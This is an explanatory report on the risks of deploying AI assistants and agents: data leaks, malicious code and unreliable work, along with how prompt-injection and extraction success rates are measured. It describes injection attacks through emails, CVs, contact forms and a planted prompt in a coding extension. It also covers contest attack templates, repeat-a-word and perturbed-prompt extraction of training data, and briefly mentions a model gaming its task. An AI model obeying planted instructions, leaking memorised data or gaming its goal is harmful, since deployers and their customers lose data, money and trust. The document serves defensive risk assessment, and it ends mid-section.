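# Security and reputational risks of deploying AI systems that leak data, write malicious code or do unreliable work

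## The parts of a deployed AI system and the ways it fails

Organisations use AI systems to answer customers, search internal documents, write software and draft reports. Each system is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and generates text in response. Ordinary software selects the model's input and acts on its output. These systems sometimes reveal information that should stay secret, produce code that harms whoever runs it, or deliver wrong work that looks finished. An organisation can lose money and data through these failures, as well as the trust of people who hear about them.

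Usually one organisation, the provider, develops the model or the finished product, and another, the deployer, uses it with its own staff, customers or data. Each deployment has to be judged individually, because the same model can be nearly harmless in one firm and dangerous in another. A chatbot that sees only what its user types, and answers only that user, has little to leak and no way to send it to anyone else. Connecting the same model to a customer database and a mailbox gives it customer data to leak and a way to send it out.

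### What surrounds the model

A model answers from its training and its context, which is all the text the software gives it at that moment. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a developer guide from the company that makes the Claude models, lists the usual contents of the context: system instructions, tools, outside data and the conversation history. The user's own words may be a small share of this. In Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, much of the rest comes from instruction files in the project, stored memories and reusable guides, according to the company's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026).

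The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the provider or deployer places in the context before the user's words. It describes the product the model is part of, the model's job and what the model must avoid. Current models do not rigorously separate the parts of what they read, as *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) acknowledges, so a system prompt influences the model without binding it. People easily mistake it for a control. Instructions can also conflict. When Anthropic staff read transcripts of their own work with Claude Code, they found single requests that contained both an instruction to leave documentation as appropriate and an instruction to add no comments. The company has since removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models, with no measurable loss on its coding tests.

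Retrieval means fetching documents from a store and adding them to the context so the model can use them to answer. Some systems fetch everything before the model starts. Others let the model look for files and pages as it works, which makes it harder to predict what the model will read. Anthropic reports that models recall information from the context less accurately as the context grows, though the decline is gentler in some models than in others.

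A model cannot open a file, run a command or send an email by itself. It writes a request in an agreed format, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes back into the context, where it affects the model's next step. A function that the software offers to the model is a tool, and an agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools. The US standards agency, NIST, uses nearly the same definition in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), where an agent system is at least one model plus software that equips it with tools, and the system may run with little or no human oversight.

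Permissions limit what a tool can do once the software calls it. They attach to an account or a key and apply regardless of what the model writes. Some systems also ask a person to approve certain steps. For example, the command-line coding agent from GitHub, which runs the largest code-hosting site, shows a "permission prompt" when it needs the user to approve a step such as changing a file. Díaz and colleagues want the system's logs to record the inputs, the tools called, the details passed to each tool, the outputs and, ideally, the intermediate reasoning. These logs will contain much of the sensitive data that passed through the system, so they need protection too.

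### One refund request

The following example uses an invented online retailer and round figures. The retailer has deployed two AI systems. The first is a customer-service assistant that handles 50,000 conversations a month and has access to customer records and incoming email. The retailer built it on a model that it rents from a provider, writing the system prompt and connecting the tools itself. The second is a coding agent that 100 developers use. The retailer bought it as a finished product.

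Suppose a customer emails to say that her $149 coat arrived with a broken zip and asks for a refund. The assistant's software builds a context from the system prompt, her email and her earlier messages, then adds the passages about returns that best match from the firm's documents. From this context, the model writes a request to look up the order. The software checks that the assistant's account may read the order table, runs the query and adds the result to the context. If the firm wrote the query too broadly, the result includes her full purchase history and home address, which the task did not need.

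The model now checks the purchase date against the returns policy and writes a second request, for a $149 refund. Permissions matter again here, because the firm may have set a limit on refunds in the payment software or may only have mentioned one in the system prompt. The payment goes through, the model drafts a reply, the software formats and sends it, and the log records the whole exchange.

Google has published a sample agent that handles refunds, and Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* describes how a dishonest customer could exploit such an agent. The customer has a $149 order but tells the agent to refund $10,000 and to run code that exposes environment variables, where programs often keep passwords and keys. An agent with a shared database connection, running its code on an unprotected machine, could approve the payment and reveal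 the keys. Forbidding refunds above the order's value in the system prompt would not reliably prevent this, because a manipulated model can ignore the instruction and a model update can change how the model responds to it. Google's sample enforces the transaction limit in separate software, which applies fixed rules to each action before it takes effect.

### Three failures and their causes

A system leaks data when it shows private or confidential material to someone who has no right to see it. Harmful code can be malicious or vulnerable, and the two need different tests. Malicious code does harm that someone intended, even if neither the user nor the model intended it. Vulnerable code contains a mistake that an attacker could later exploit. Unreliable work is output or action that is wrong, incomplete or unfit for its purpose, such as a bad summary or a refund to the wrong person. Its best-known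 form is hallucination, in which a model presents a false statement as true or an invented source or software package as real.

The same failure can have different causes. Sometimes the system errs without anyone manipulating it. Díaz and colleagues give the example of an agent that is asked to email Mike about a project, picks the wrong Mike and sends him confidential material. NIST adds that a model no one has tampered with can game its task, satisfying the wording of a goal while defeating its purpose.

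Sometimes an outsider manipulates the system, above all through prompt injection, in which the outsider places text where the system will read it and the model follows it as if it were an instruction. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* stresses that the misleading text comes from a third party, neither the user nor the AI. Sometimes the system's own user misuses it. The software developer Simon Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, strictly distinguishes these two causes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). He uses "jailbreaking" for cases where a user directly tricks a model into doing something embarrassing. He worries that developers who confuse the two will dismiss injection as the model vendor's public-relations problem, when it threatens their own data.

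In the invented firm, the combinations might look like this:

| | The system errs unprompted | An outsider manipulates it | Its own user misuses it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reveals sensitive information | The assistant puts one customer's order history in a reply to another | Hidden text in an email attachment leads the assistant to forward customer records | A customer persuades the assistant to read out a neighbour's address |
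| Produces harmful code | The coding agent writes a login page that an attacker can bypass | Text on a web page leads the coding agent to install a malicious package | A developer asks for a script that secretly copies customer data to a private account |
| Does unreliable work | The assistant quotes a returns policy that does not exist | A planted page puts a false claim into the coding agent's technical summary | A customer coaxes the assistant into promising a free coat |

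The last two columns are easy to confuse for a customer-service assistant, because its users are members of the public. The distinction depends on whether the person trying to misdirect the assistant is the one talking to it. A customer who demands $10,000 for her own $149 order is misusing the assistant as its user. If she forwards an invoice in which a stranger has hidden instructions, the stranger is manipulating the assistant and she may be one of the victims.

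How a firm can estimate the risk of a failure depends on the cause. If the assistant makes a serious mistake unprompted in one conversation out of a thousand, the firm can expect about 50 such mistakes a month, scattered across ordinary customers. Attackers, however, cause failures deliberately. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a collection from his weblog, calls stopping 99% of attacks a failing grade in application security, because an attacker will find the one in a hundred that works. The firm can therefore use the failure rate on ordinary requests to estimate how often honest customers will run into trouble, but it can infer very little from that rate about a determined thief. Misuse by the firm's own developers differs from both cases because they already have access to much of the code and data, and the firm can check logs to see who asked for what.

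### Provider and deployer, security and reputation

European law also separates the organisation that makes a system from the one that uses it. Under the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a provider develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. The invented retailer is plainly a deployer. But it built its assistant around another company's model, which makes it a "downstream provider" under the Act, so it may also owe some of a provider's duties. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) traces how Article 25 can change an organisation's role so that whoever controls a system is accountable for it.

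The distinction also matters in practice because the provider and the deployer control different parts of the system. The provider can train the model to resist manipulation, while the deployer decides which mailboxes and databases to connect to it. Willison says vendors promptly fixed almost all of the data-theft holes that researchers had reported in their products, usually by blocking the route through which the data left. But he argues that those vendors cannot protect users who combine tools from different sources themselves.

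A security failure at the provider can also harm the deployer. Lazzaro (2025) reports in *AI coding tools exploded in 2025* that a hacker got into the official extension for Amazon's Q coding assistant that year and planted a prompt directing Q to wipe users' files and disrupt their cloud systems. The altered version passed Amazon's verification and stayed publicly available for two days, so even a careful deployer could have installed it.

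Amazon said that the attack affected no customer resources, but it alarmed many security specialists and developers. The hacker reportedly wanted to expose what he saw as the company's security theatre. The incident illustrates why security and reputational exposure need separate estimates. Exposure is what an organisation stands to lose from a failure, given how likely the failure is and how large the loss would be. Security exposure includes stolen data, damaged systems, fraudulent payments and repair work. Reputational exposure is the loss that follows when customers, investors or regulators think worse of the organisation.

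Security and reputational harm do not always occur together. In January 2024 the delivery firm DPD switched off its customer-service bot after customers discovered that it would swear at their command. The *Economist*, in a passage Willison reproduces, judged the episode annoying rather than costly. When customer records are stolen quietly, the security loss is complete before anyone outside the company hears of it. Giving a system more access increases both risks. Díaz and colleagues tie the potential for financial loss, data breaches and reputational damage to the sensitivity of the actions that an agent may take.

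### The three-column list

The first step in any assessment is therefore to list, in three columns, the private data that the system can read, the text from outsiders that it reads, and the places where its output or actions can go. The columns follow Willison's rule of June 2025 that an attacker can use an agent to steal private data if the agent has access to that data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate externally. He calls this combination the lethal trifecta.

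Data theft requires all three because each makes one step possible. Text from outsiders carries the thief's instruction to the model, which has no reliable way to tell whose instructions it is reading. Access to private data gives the hijacked agent something to steal. The agent must also be able to send the data somewhere the thief can see it. Otherwise, the agent may follow the instruction exactly, but the records will stay inside the firm.

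A single tool can fill all three columns. A mailbox holds private messages, accepts text from anyone who knows the address, and sends mail. Willison gives the example of a GitHub connector that let an agent read public bug reports, which an attacker could write. The agent could also read private code and publish proposed changes, which could expose that code.

Filling in the columns completely is the hard part, because some entries are easy to overlook. In one attack that Willison describes, researchers put instructions for Salesforce's agent into a company's sales contact form, then waited for an employee to ask the agent about the new lead. Another attack involved Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could send messages to its user's own inbox without approval. The messages could contain images stored on outside servers, and when the user opened a message, the request for the image could carry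 data to an attacker. Anthropic's Claude Cowork allowed traffic only to a list of approved sites, but the list included Anthropic's own file-upload service, and researchers showed that an agent could upload a victim's files there into an attacker's account.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the third column to include any ability to change the state of a system, as well as external communication, because a hijacked agent that can delete a database can do damage without communicating externally. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of the three properties within a session. An agent that needs all three should not run autonomously and needs a person's approval or some other reliable check.

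For the invented firm, the list comes out as follows:

| | Private data it can read | Text from outsiders it reads | Where its output or actions can go |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer-service assistant | Customer records, including names, addresses, orders and past conversations | Chat messages; incoming email with its attachments | Replies by chat and email; refunds; changes to customer records |
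| Coding agent | Source code; passwords and keys on developers' machines; any internal system the developer can open | Web pages; public documentation; other people's software packages; bug reports that quote customers | The firm's code; commands on the developer's machine; requests to outside websites |

Every cell in both rows is filled. The coding agent's row is longer because such agents have the same privileges as the developer who runs them, as John Cranney of the training firm Secure Code Warrior told Lazzaro. They also install other people's packages as they work, often with nobody watching. In a 2025 survey of 49,000 developers that Lazzaro cites, 84% said they were using AI coding tools and 51% used them daily.

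That row could be shorter for a different product. According to GitHub, its cloud-based coding agent works in a temporary environment behind a firewall that blocks connections to unauthorised hosts by default. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* explains that the agent can push its work only to branches set aside for it, and that the person who asked for a change cannot approve it. The agent still reads code and can produce bad code, but it has far fewer ways to send anything out.

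Meta's example of an email bot gives three ways to break the chain, but only the third suits the customer-service assistant. The first, accepting mail only from trusted senders, would shut out most customers. The second, cutting off access to customer records, would stop the assistant from looking up orders. The third is to let the assistant write only to the address on the customer's account and have a member of staff approve anything else. Even this works only if the assistant can read only that customer's records, because a thief could otherwise open an account and have other customers' records sent to it.

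People disagree about how strictly the rule still needs to be followed. In August 2026 Anthropic reported an outside evaluation in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its newest models in Claude Code's "auto mode", where software screens the agent's actions instead of a human constantly approving them. One of its engineers said the announcement should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison wrote that he would love to believe it but wanted more independent confirmation. He also described an attack that he doubted any such screening could stop, in which a package's ordinary-looking setup instructions tell the agent to run a second, malicious package. The result weakens his 2025 claim that an attacker can "easily" trick such an agent, at least for that product in that mode. It provides little evidence about the safety of an assistant that a retailer has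 assembled itself, and the retailer would still need the list to work out what a successful attack could take.

The firm cannot use the list to predict mistakes. Meta warns that a design that satisfies its rule may still suffer from agent errors, hallucinations and excessive privileges. The assistant can misread the returns policy, and the coding agent can delete the wrong table, without any outsider's involvement. The firm will find those failures only by testing the systems on ordinary work.

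## Testing whether outsiders can give the system instructions

Since strangers can write much of what the retailer's two systems read, the retailer needs to know how often a stranger's text can take control of the model. Researchers measure this as an attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve their goal. The rate means little without the test conditions. Testers have published rates from 0.5% to 63% for one model, Claude Opus 4.5, and these can all be correct because the attackers differed in skill and number of attempts.

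### Why a model follows a stranger's instructions

A language model processes its context as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next token. The system prompt and a customer's email therefore reach the assistant's model as parts of the same sequence. The software can mark where each part begins, and providers train their models to put the retailer's instructions ahead of anything in the email. This training makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the email, but the model can still follow them because text anywhere in the sequence can affect the tokens it predicts.

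*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs. An applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may do so. David C, a technical director at the Centre, wrote the article after noticing that many experienced security professionals mistook prompt injection for a familiar problem with a known fix.

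SQL injection is a familiar attack on databases, nearly 30 years old. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to a database. A careless website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can make the database run it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The developer sends the command with blanks in it and supplies the visitor's words separately, and the database engine treats those words as values to store or compare, never as commands.

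This fix works because a database engine handles commands and values differently. According to David C, a model has no such difference to enforce, since it only predicts the next token. Developers can try to detect injected instructions, train models to prefer the real ones, or mark outside text as data. He thinks all three are worth doing, but they impose a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He is warier of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

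David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its special privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that they can't fully repair a model. An organisation should therefore, in his view, reduce the chance and the impact of an attack, and reconsider using a model at all if it can't tolerate the remaining risk. His argument is a good reason not to expect a guarantee against attacks, but only experiments can establish how often they succeed.

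### The Gray Swan competition

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, held a three-week public contest with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (about 3%). The contest's sponsors were the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies, some of whose models were among the targets.

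Each of the 41 scenarios began with a user giving an agent an ordinary task. The participant wrote text for one place that an outsider could plausibly control, such as an email or a code comment, and tried to make the agent take a particular harmful action. In one scenario, the user asked about urgent emails. The participant, who controlled a marketing email, had to make the agent mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign that anything had gone wrong.

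Attackers succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Gemini in all 37. A firm can't infer these rates from how capable a model is. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored about 85% on a test of difficult science questions, but attackers succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini as against Kimi K2.

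Attacks succeeded most often, in 4.8% of attempts, against agents that called tools for tasks such as shopping and finance. These agents are the closest match to the retailer's assistant. The rate was 3.1% for agents that operated a screen with mouse and keyboard, and 2.5% for coding agents. Opus 4.5, however, was most vulnerable when operating a screen.

Attackers can reuse the same idea against different targets. One template, which presents the task to the model as a simulation with its own control panel, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Successful attacks also accumulated at a roughly steady pace throughout the contest, so participants were not running out of attacks that worked.

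The contest rates are poor estimates of what would happen to a real firm. They are too high in one respect, because participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to cause, while a thief writing to the retailer would have to guess. But the requirement to hide the attack lowers the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those attacks also passed the check on its reply. The 16% is more useful for estimating a security loss, because once the retailer's assistant has sent customer records to a thief, it hardly helps that the assistant mentions it afterwards.

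### One model, many rates

Claude Opus 4.5 did best in the contest, and other tests of it produced much higher numbers. Gray Swan also tested the model with attacks it called "very strong", and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the results. Anthropic itself tested the model in a web browser, using an attacker that adapted to the model's responses.

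| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | What the rate counts | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contest participants of mixed skill (Dziemian and colleagues) | Share of all attempts | 0.5% |
| Replay of 2,679 attacks that had each beaten some model (Dziemian and colleagues) | Share of those attacks | 2.5% |
| Gray Swan's very strong attacks (The Decoder) | Chance of at least one success in 1, 10 and 100 attempts | 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% |
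| Adaptive attacker in a browser, 100 attempts per scenario (Anthropic) | Share of attacks that the model encountered | 8.0% for the model alone, 1.4% with improved safeguards |

The contest figure is low partly because it includes every beginner's failed drafts, which a replay of attacks that have already worked leaves out. The 63% is the chance that a persistent attacker gets through at least once. A provider can report a smaller number by quoting the rate per attempt instead of the rate for 100 attempts, and a critic can do the reverse.

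If attempts were independent and each had probability p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 4.7%, that gives 38% after ten attempts and over 99% after 100. The measured figures were 33.6% and 63%, so the attempts were evidently not independent. In some situations an early attempt succeeded, while in more than a third all 100 attempts failed.

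Deployers can partly limit the number of attempts through monitoring. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls in the logs may reveal them early. If a firm using Opus 4.5 blocked such an attacker after ten attempts, the attacker's chance of success would fall from 63% to about 34%.

### The rates that providers reported in 2026

Providers usually publish a system card, a report on testing and safety, with each new model. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 uses a benchmark that Gray Swan built with 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Gray Swan's partners included the British and American government AI institutes and several model developers. A single attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0%. The 15-attempt rate was 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and 20.0% for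 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The lowest rate for any other company's model was 16.5%, for Muse Spark. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, while rival models ran on their public services, which may have had extra safeguards.

If each attempt against Opus 5 had an independent 0.2% chance of success, at least one of fifteen would succeed 3.0% of the time, but the reported figure is 2.0%. Rounding explains part of the gap, because a true rate of 0.15% would round to 0.2% and give 2.2%. The rest suggests that successes cluster in a few scenarios.

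Suppose, for example, that 27 of the 28 scenarios never fail and one fails in 5.6% of attempts. Averaged across all 28, the failure rate is 0.2% per attempt and the chance that an attack succeeds within 15 attempts is 2.1%, very close to the reported figure. In the weak scenario, that chance is 58%. The 2% average would greatly understate the danger from these attacks for a firm whose system resembles the weak scenario, and overstate it for everyone else. A firm should find out which scenarios failed and compare them with its own list of what the system reads and does.

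In September Anthropic published the card for Claude Fable 5.1, with results from an enlarged benchmark of 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Fable 5.1 failed in 0.1% of single attempts and 1.0% of 15-attempt series. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, failed in 9.2% of 15-attempt series, and most others failed in 24% to 53%. Nearly all of Fable 5.1's failures occurred when it was operating a screen. Its 15-attempt failure rate was 4.1% there, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use, although tool use had been the weakest area for most models in the contest.

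These rates reflect the product's safeguards as well as the model. A filter meant to stop misuse in cybersecurity diverted about half of Fable 5.1's coding runs to the older Opus 4.8, as it would for real users. Attacks succeeded about equally often on diverted and undiverted runs, but with five successes in about 7,100 runs, the test could easily have missed a difference. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the model card for Fable 5.1's successor. A firm choosing the newer model should use the rates in that card's section on prompt injection.

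Not every provider publishes such figures. In early 2026 VentureBeat compared the leading companies' disclosures and found large gaps. It had to use results from an outside tester, Promptfoo, to show how persistent attacks affect OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Promptfoo's success rate rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when its attacks ran over several turns of conversation. Those attacks were jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, so the figures don't measure vulnerability to injection. But they are a reason to be cautious about the Gray Swan contest's results, because the contest allowed only one turn. Some developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, commission injection tests. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes three sets of adversarial tests by Gray Swan, two of them on prompt injection.

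### Fixed attack sets and adaptive attackers

In Anthropic's two cards, Opus 5's 15-attempt rate was 2.0% on the July benchmark and 4.8% on the September one. The main change was the addition of new scenarios and attacks. A smaller difference was that the September runs included the diversion to an older model. A rate from a fixed set of attacks measures resistance only to those attacks, so it can go out of date even if the model doesn't change.

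Fixed sets of attacks also tend to make the models that providers report on look more secure than they are. Anthropic explains that models do worse on the benchmark if they were targets in the contests that supplied its attacks, because participants tailored their attacks to those models. Anthropic's September card leaves those models out to make the comparison fair. The remaining models therefore faced only attacks written for other models, whereas a thief who wants the retailer's data can write attacks for the retailer's model.

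Test results depend heavily on which model the attacks were first successful against. Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks from each model on all the others. The 44 attacks in the replay set that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had beaten the open-weight model Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. A firm that tests a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones will probably get a reassuring success rate of zero and learn almost nothing about the model's security.

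Anthropic tested Opus 5 against adaptive attackers, which change their attacks in response to what the model does. The tests of coding and operating a screen used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, and the browser test used attacks by professional testers. The results below are for the model with extended thinking, in which it reasons at length before it answers.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Model alone: attempts that succeeded | Model alone: scenarios beaten | With safeguards: attempts that succeeded | With safeguards: scenarios beaten |
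| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Operating a screen | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Web browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

The coding row shows that a low success rate per attempt can understate the risk. Fewer than six attempts in a thousand succeeded, but an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded in a third of the scenarios. Screen operation had almost the same rate per attempt, but all of its roughly 15 successes came from a single scenario. Even the coding results may make Opus 5 look safer than it is, because Shade had trained on earlier models and then applied what it had learned to Opus 5.

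The safeguards in the first two rows are probes, programs that inspect what a tool returns and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction before the model acts on it. In the browser, Anthropic used auto mode, which adds a second program to block dangerous actions. These safeguards can matter more than the choice of model. Claude Mythos 5 did well on the July benchmark, with an attack success rate of 2.6% within 15 attempts, but in the browser, attacks succeeded in 29.7% of attempts without safeguards and in none with auto mode.

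The figures with safeguards may apply to the retailer's coding agent if Anthropic tested that product with the same settings. For the customer-service assistant, the figures for the model alone are a closer guide unless the retailer has added comparable safeguards.

### What a zero is worth

Passing every test doesn't show that the true failure rate is zero. Under the rule of three, if n independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is about 3/n. A system with failure rate p passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, and the upper bound is the value of p at which this probability is 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, p is roughly 3/n when n is large.

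For the 129 browser scenarios, the rule gives an upper bound of 3/129, or 2.3%. The test could therefore have recorded no successful attacks even if attackers with ten attempts could beat Opus 5 in auto mode in as many as one in 43 scenarios of this kind. The scenario is the safer unit to count because attempts within a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, as the screen-operation test showed. Counting all 1,290 attempts instead would reduce the bound to 0.23%. The same caution applies to the outside evaluation from August, in which all 720 injection attempts failed. The rule gives a bound of about 0.4% per attempt if the attempts were independent, and a higher one if they were not.

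The bound also makes small differences hard to interpret. In auto mode, Opus 4.8 failed in one of 129 browser scenarios and Opus 5 in none, which is no real evidence that Opus 5 is safer in that mode. Without safeguards, the two models clearly differ, with Opus 4.8 failing in 31.5% of attempts and Opus 5 in 3.7%.

No formula can correct for testing the wrong scenarios. The 2.3% figure applies to scenarios like the ones Anthropic chose, with attackers like the ones it employed. The retailer's assistant reads email and issues refunds, so finding no failures in a web browser test does not put an upper limit on its failure rate.

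### Whether the problem is nearly solved

Many security specialists doubt that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection. In August 2025, the security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). That December, OpenAI conceded that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The article's headline shows how much more optimistic the mood had become by July 2026.

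Sceptics point to the mechanism, which all current language models share, and to the record of earlier defences. Dziemian and colleagues and Anthropic both cite 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues, in which adaptive attackers broke published defences, including some that had reported attack success rates of 0%. That record is the best reason to be cautious about a newly reported rate of 0%. However, it concerns older defences, and a firm cannot tell from either the record or the mechanism how much effort the next successful attack will take.

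The optimists' evidence is strong, but only for particular models in particular products, facing a limited number of attempts. In the browser test, Anthropic's figures for its Opus models without safeguards fell more than eightfold in one generation, and auto mode reduced them to zero or almost zero. Anthropic also argues that its adaptive tests are harsher than reality, because real attackers don't know the system's details and risk detection with each attempt. But it doesn't claim to have eliminated the risk, and it still calls preventing injection one of its highest priorities.

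The two positions are compatible, because a defence that fails very rarely is still not a guarantee. Schneier's statement holds if "secure" means that no attack can work, but it is a poor guide to how easily an attacker can now beat the best-protected products. The measured rates are still useful for choosing between models and safeguards. The retailer should assume that some attack will eventually succeed and limit what that attack could do. At a success rate of 0.1% per attempt, an attacker who sends 1,000 different malicious emails can expect about one success. If the attacker sends 1,000 copies of the same email, the result is more likely to be no successes or a great many.

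### Testing the retailer's own assistant

No provider has tested the assistant that the retailer built, so the retailer has to do it. The tester should plant instructions in chat messages, emails and attachments, the three places where this assistant receives text from outsiders. The instructions should call for an action that the retailer would never want but can safely simulate, such as a refund to a dummy account. The assistant should run with the same tools, permissions and safeguards as in real use. It fails the test if the logs show that it took the forbidden action, whatever it told the customer.

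The tester should be free to revise an attack after seeing how the assistant responds, and should record the number of attempts as well as the successes. Gray Swan has published the software from its contest, so a firm can run its own attacks in those scenarios. It also published 95 of the successful attacks, but chose ones that had worked on Qwen and failed on every closed model. If the retailer rents a closed model, it will learn very little from finding that its assistant resists those 95.

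By the rule of three, the retailer needs 300 independent tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed, and 3,000 to show that fewer than 0.1% do. Rewording one attack 300 times doesn't count as 300 independent tests. The results also no longer apply once the provider updates the model, and a newer model isn't necessarily more robust in every respect. Mythos 5 had less than half of Opus 4.8's failure rate on the July benchmark, but the two were almost equally easy to attack in the browser without safeguards.

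## Testing whether the system reveals sensitive information

An outsider's instructions can make an AI system leak data, but many leaks happen without an attacker. The sensitive information may come from the model's training data, the system prompt or a document the software retrieved. An employee may also leak it by typing it into another company's product. A tester has to check each of these routes separately, because finding no leak through one is almost no evidence about the others.

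### Secrets from the training data

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that came next in each passage. If a passage appears often enough in the training data, the model can give almost all the probability to the original wording at every step. It will then reproduce the passage when someone supplies the opening words. Researchers call this memorisation, and they use the term "extraction" for recovering the passage from the model.

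*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper et al., 2026) describes the standard test. The tester takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly. The probability of the whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it falls quickly with length. A model that gives each correct token a 99% probability will produce all 50 about 61% of the time. At 95% per token, the probability drops to 8%, and at 80% to about one in 70,000.

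In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of verbatim training passages, including rare and sensitive ones, from a language model by querying it. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises later work, which found that larger models memorise more and that models memorise more of what they see repeatedly. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues asked the model behind ChatGPT to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever, and it eventually produced stretches of its training data. They counted only passages of at least 50 tokens that exactly matched text the model had probably trained on.

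Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book and told it to continue word for word. Two models complied immediately. For the other two, the researchers resent the instruction with random changes to its spelling, capitals and word order until one version worked. They then kept asking for more text and counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. The table gives the results for the first Harry Potter book.

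| Model | Altered prompts needed | Share of the book recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

These results come from the best runs, which used different settings for each model, so they can't be used to rank the models. Most of the experiments on other books recovered 10% or less. The four models also have successors, which may behave differently. But the result shows that a commercial product's safeguards don't reliably stop it from reproducing memorised text. The procedure still worked on some of the systems in December 2025, three months after the researchers warned the companies.

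A famous novel is close to the worst case for memorisation, because the training data probably contains many copies of it. A rented model can reveal the retailer's customer records from its weights only if someone trained it on them. The retailer should therefore start by finding out whether the provider trains on the retailer's conversations, and whether its own staff plan to fine-tune the model (train it further on the firm's data). If the answer to both is no, the model can't leak customer records this way, and the remaining concern about memorisation is mostly copyright.

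### How many questions it takes

If each query has a probability p of revealing a secret, the chance that the secret appears at least once in n queries is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the same formula as for repeated attacks. When p is 0.1%, the chance over 1,000 queries is 63%. On average, the secret would take 1,000 queries to appear.

Independence, a poor assumption for injection attempts, is a better one here if the tester repeats the same prompt in fresh conversations, the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, and nobody changes the model in the meantime. Repeating a prompt is pointless on systems that always pick the most probable token, because the secret appears every time or never. In either case, the tester should try different prompts, since p can vary enormously between them.

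A leak that is unlikely in any one conversation can become likely over many conversations. Suppose that each of the retailer's 50,000 monthly conversations had a one-in-a-million chance of revealing a particular customer's address. The chance of at least one leak would be about 5% in a month and 45% in a year. A test of 1,000 queries would have a 0.1% chance of finding the problem.

At the other extreme, a model can memorise a passage but never produce it in practice. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta. They found that for some books, even a 10^−27 probability of generating a 50-token passage was evidence that the model had memorised it. No one could run enough queries for the model to produce such a passage. Cooper and colleagues would therefore call a passage extractable only if the model would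 almost certainly produce it within a realistic number of queries. That definition is sensible for researchers, but a firm needs a stricter standard because it should worry about leaking a customer's address well before the leak is almost certain.

### Planted strings

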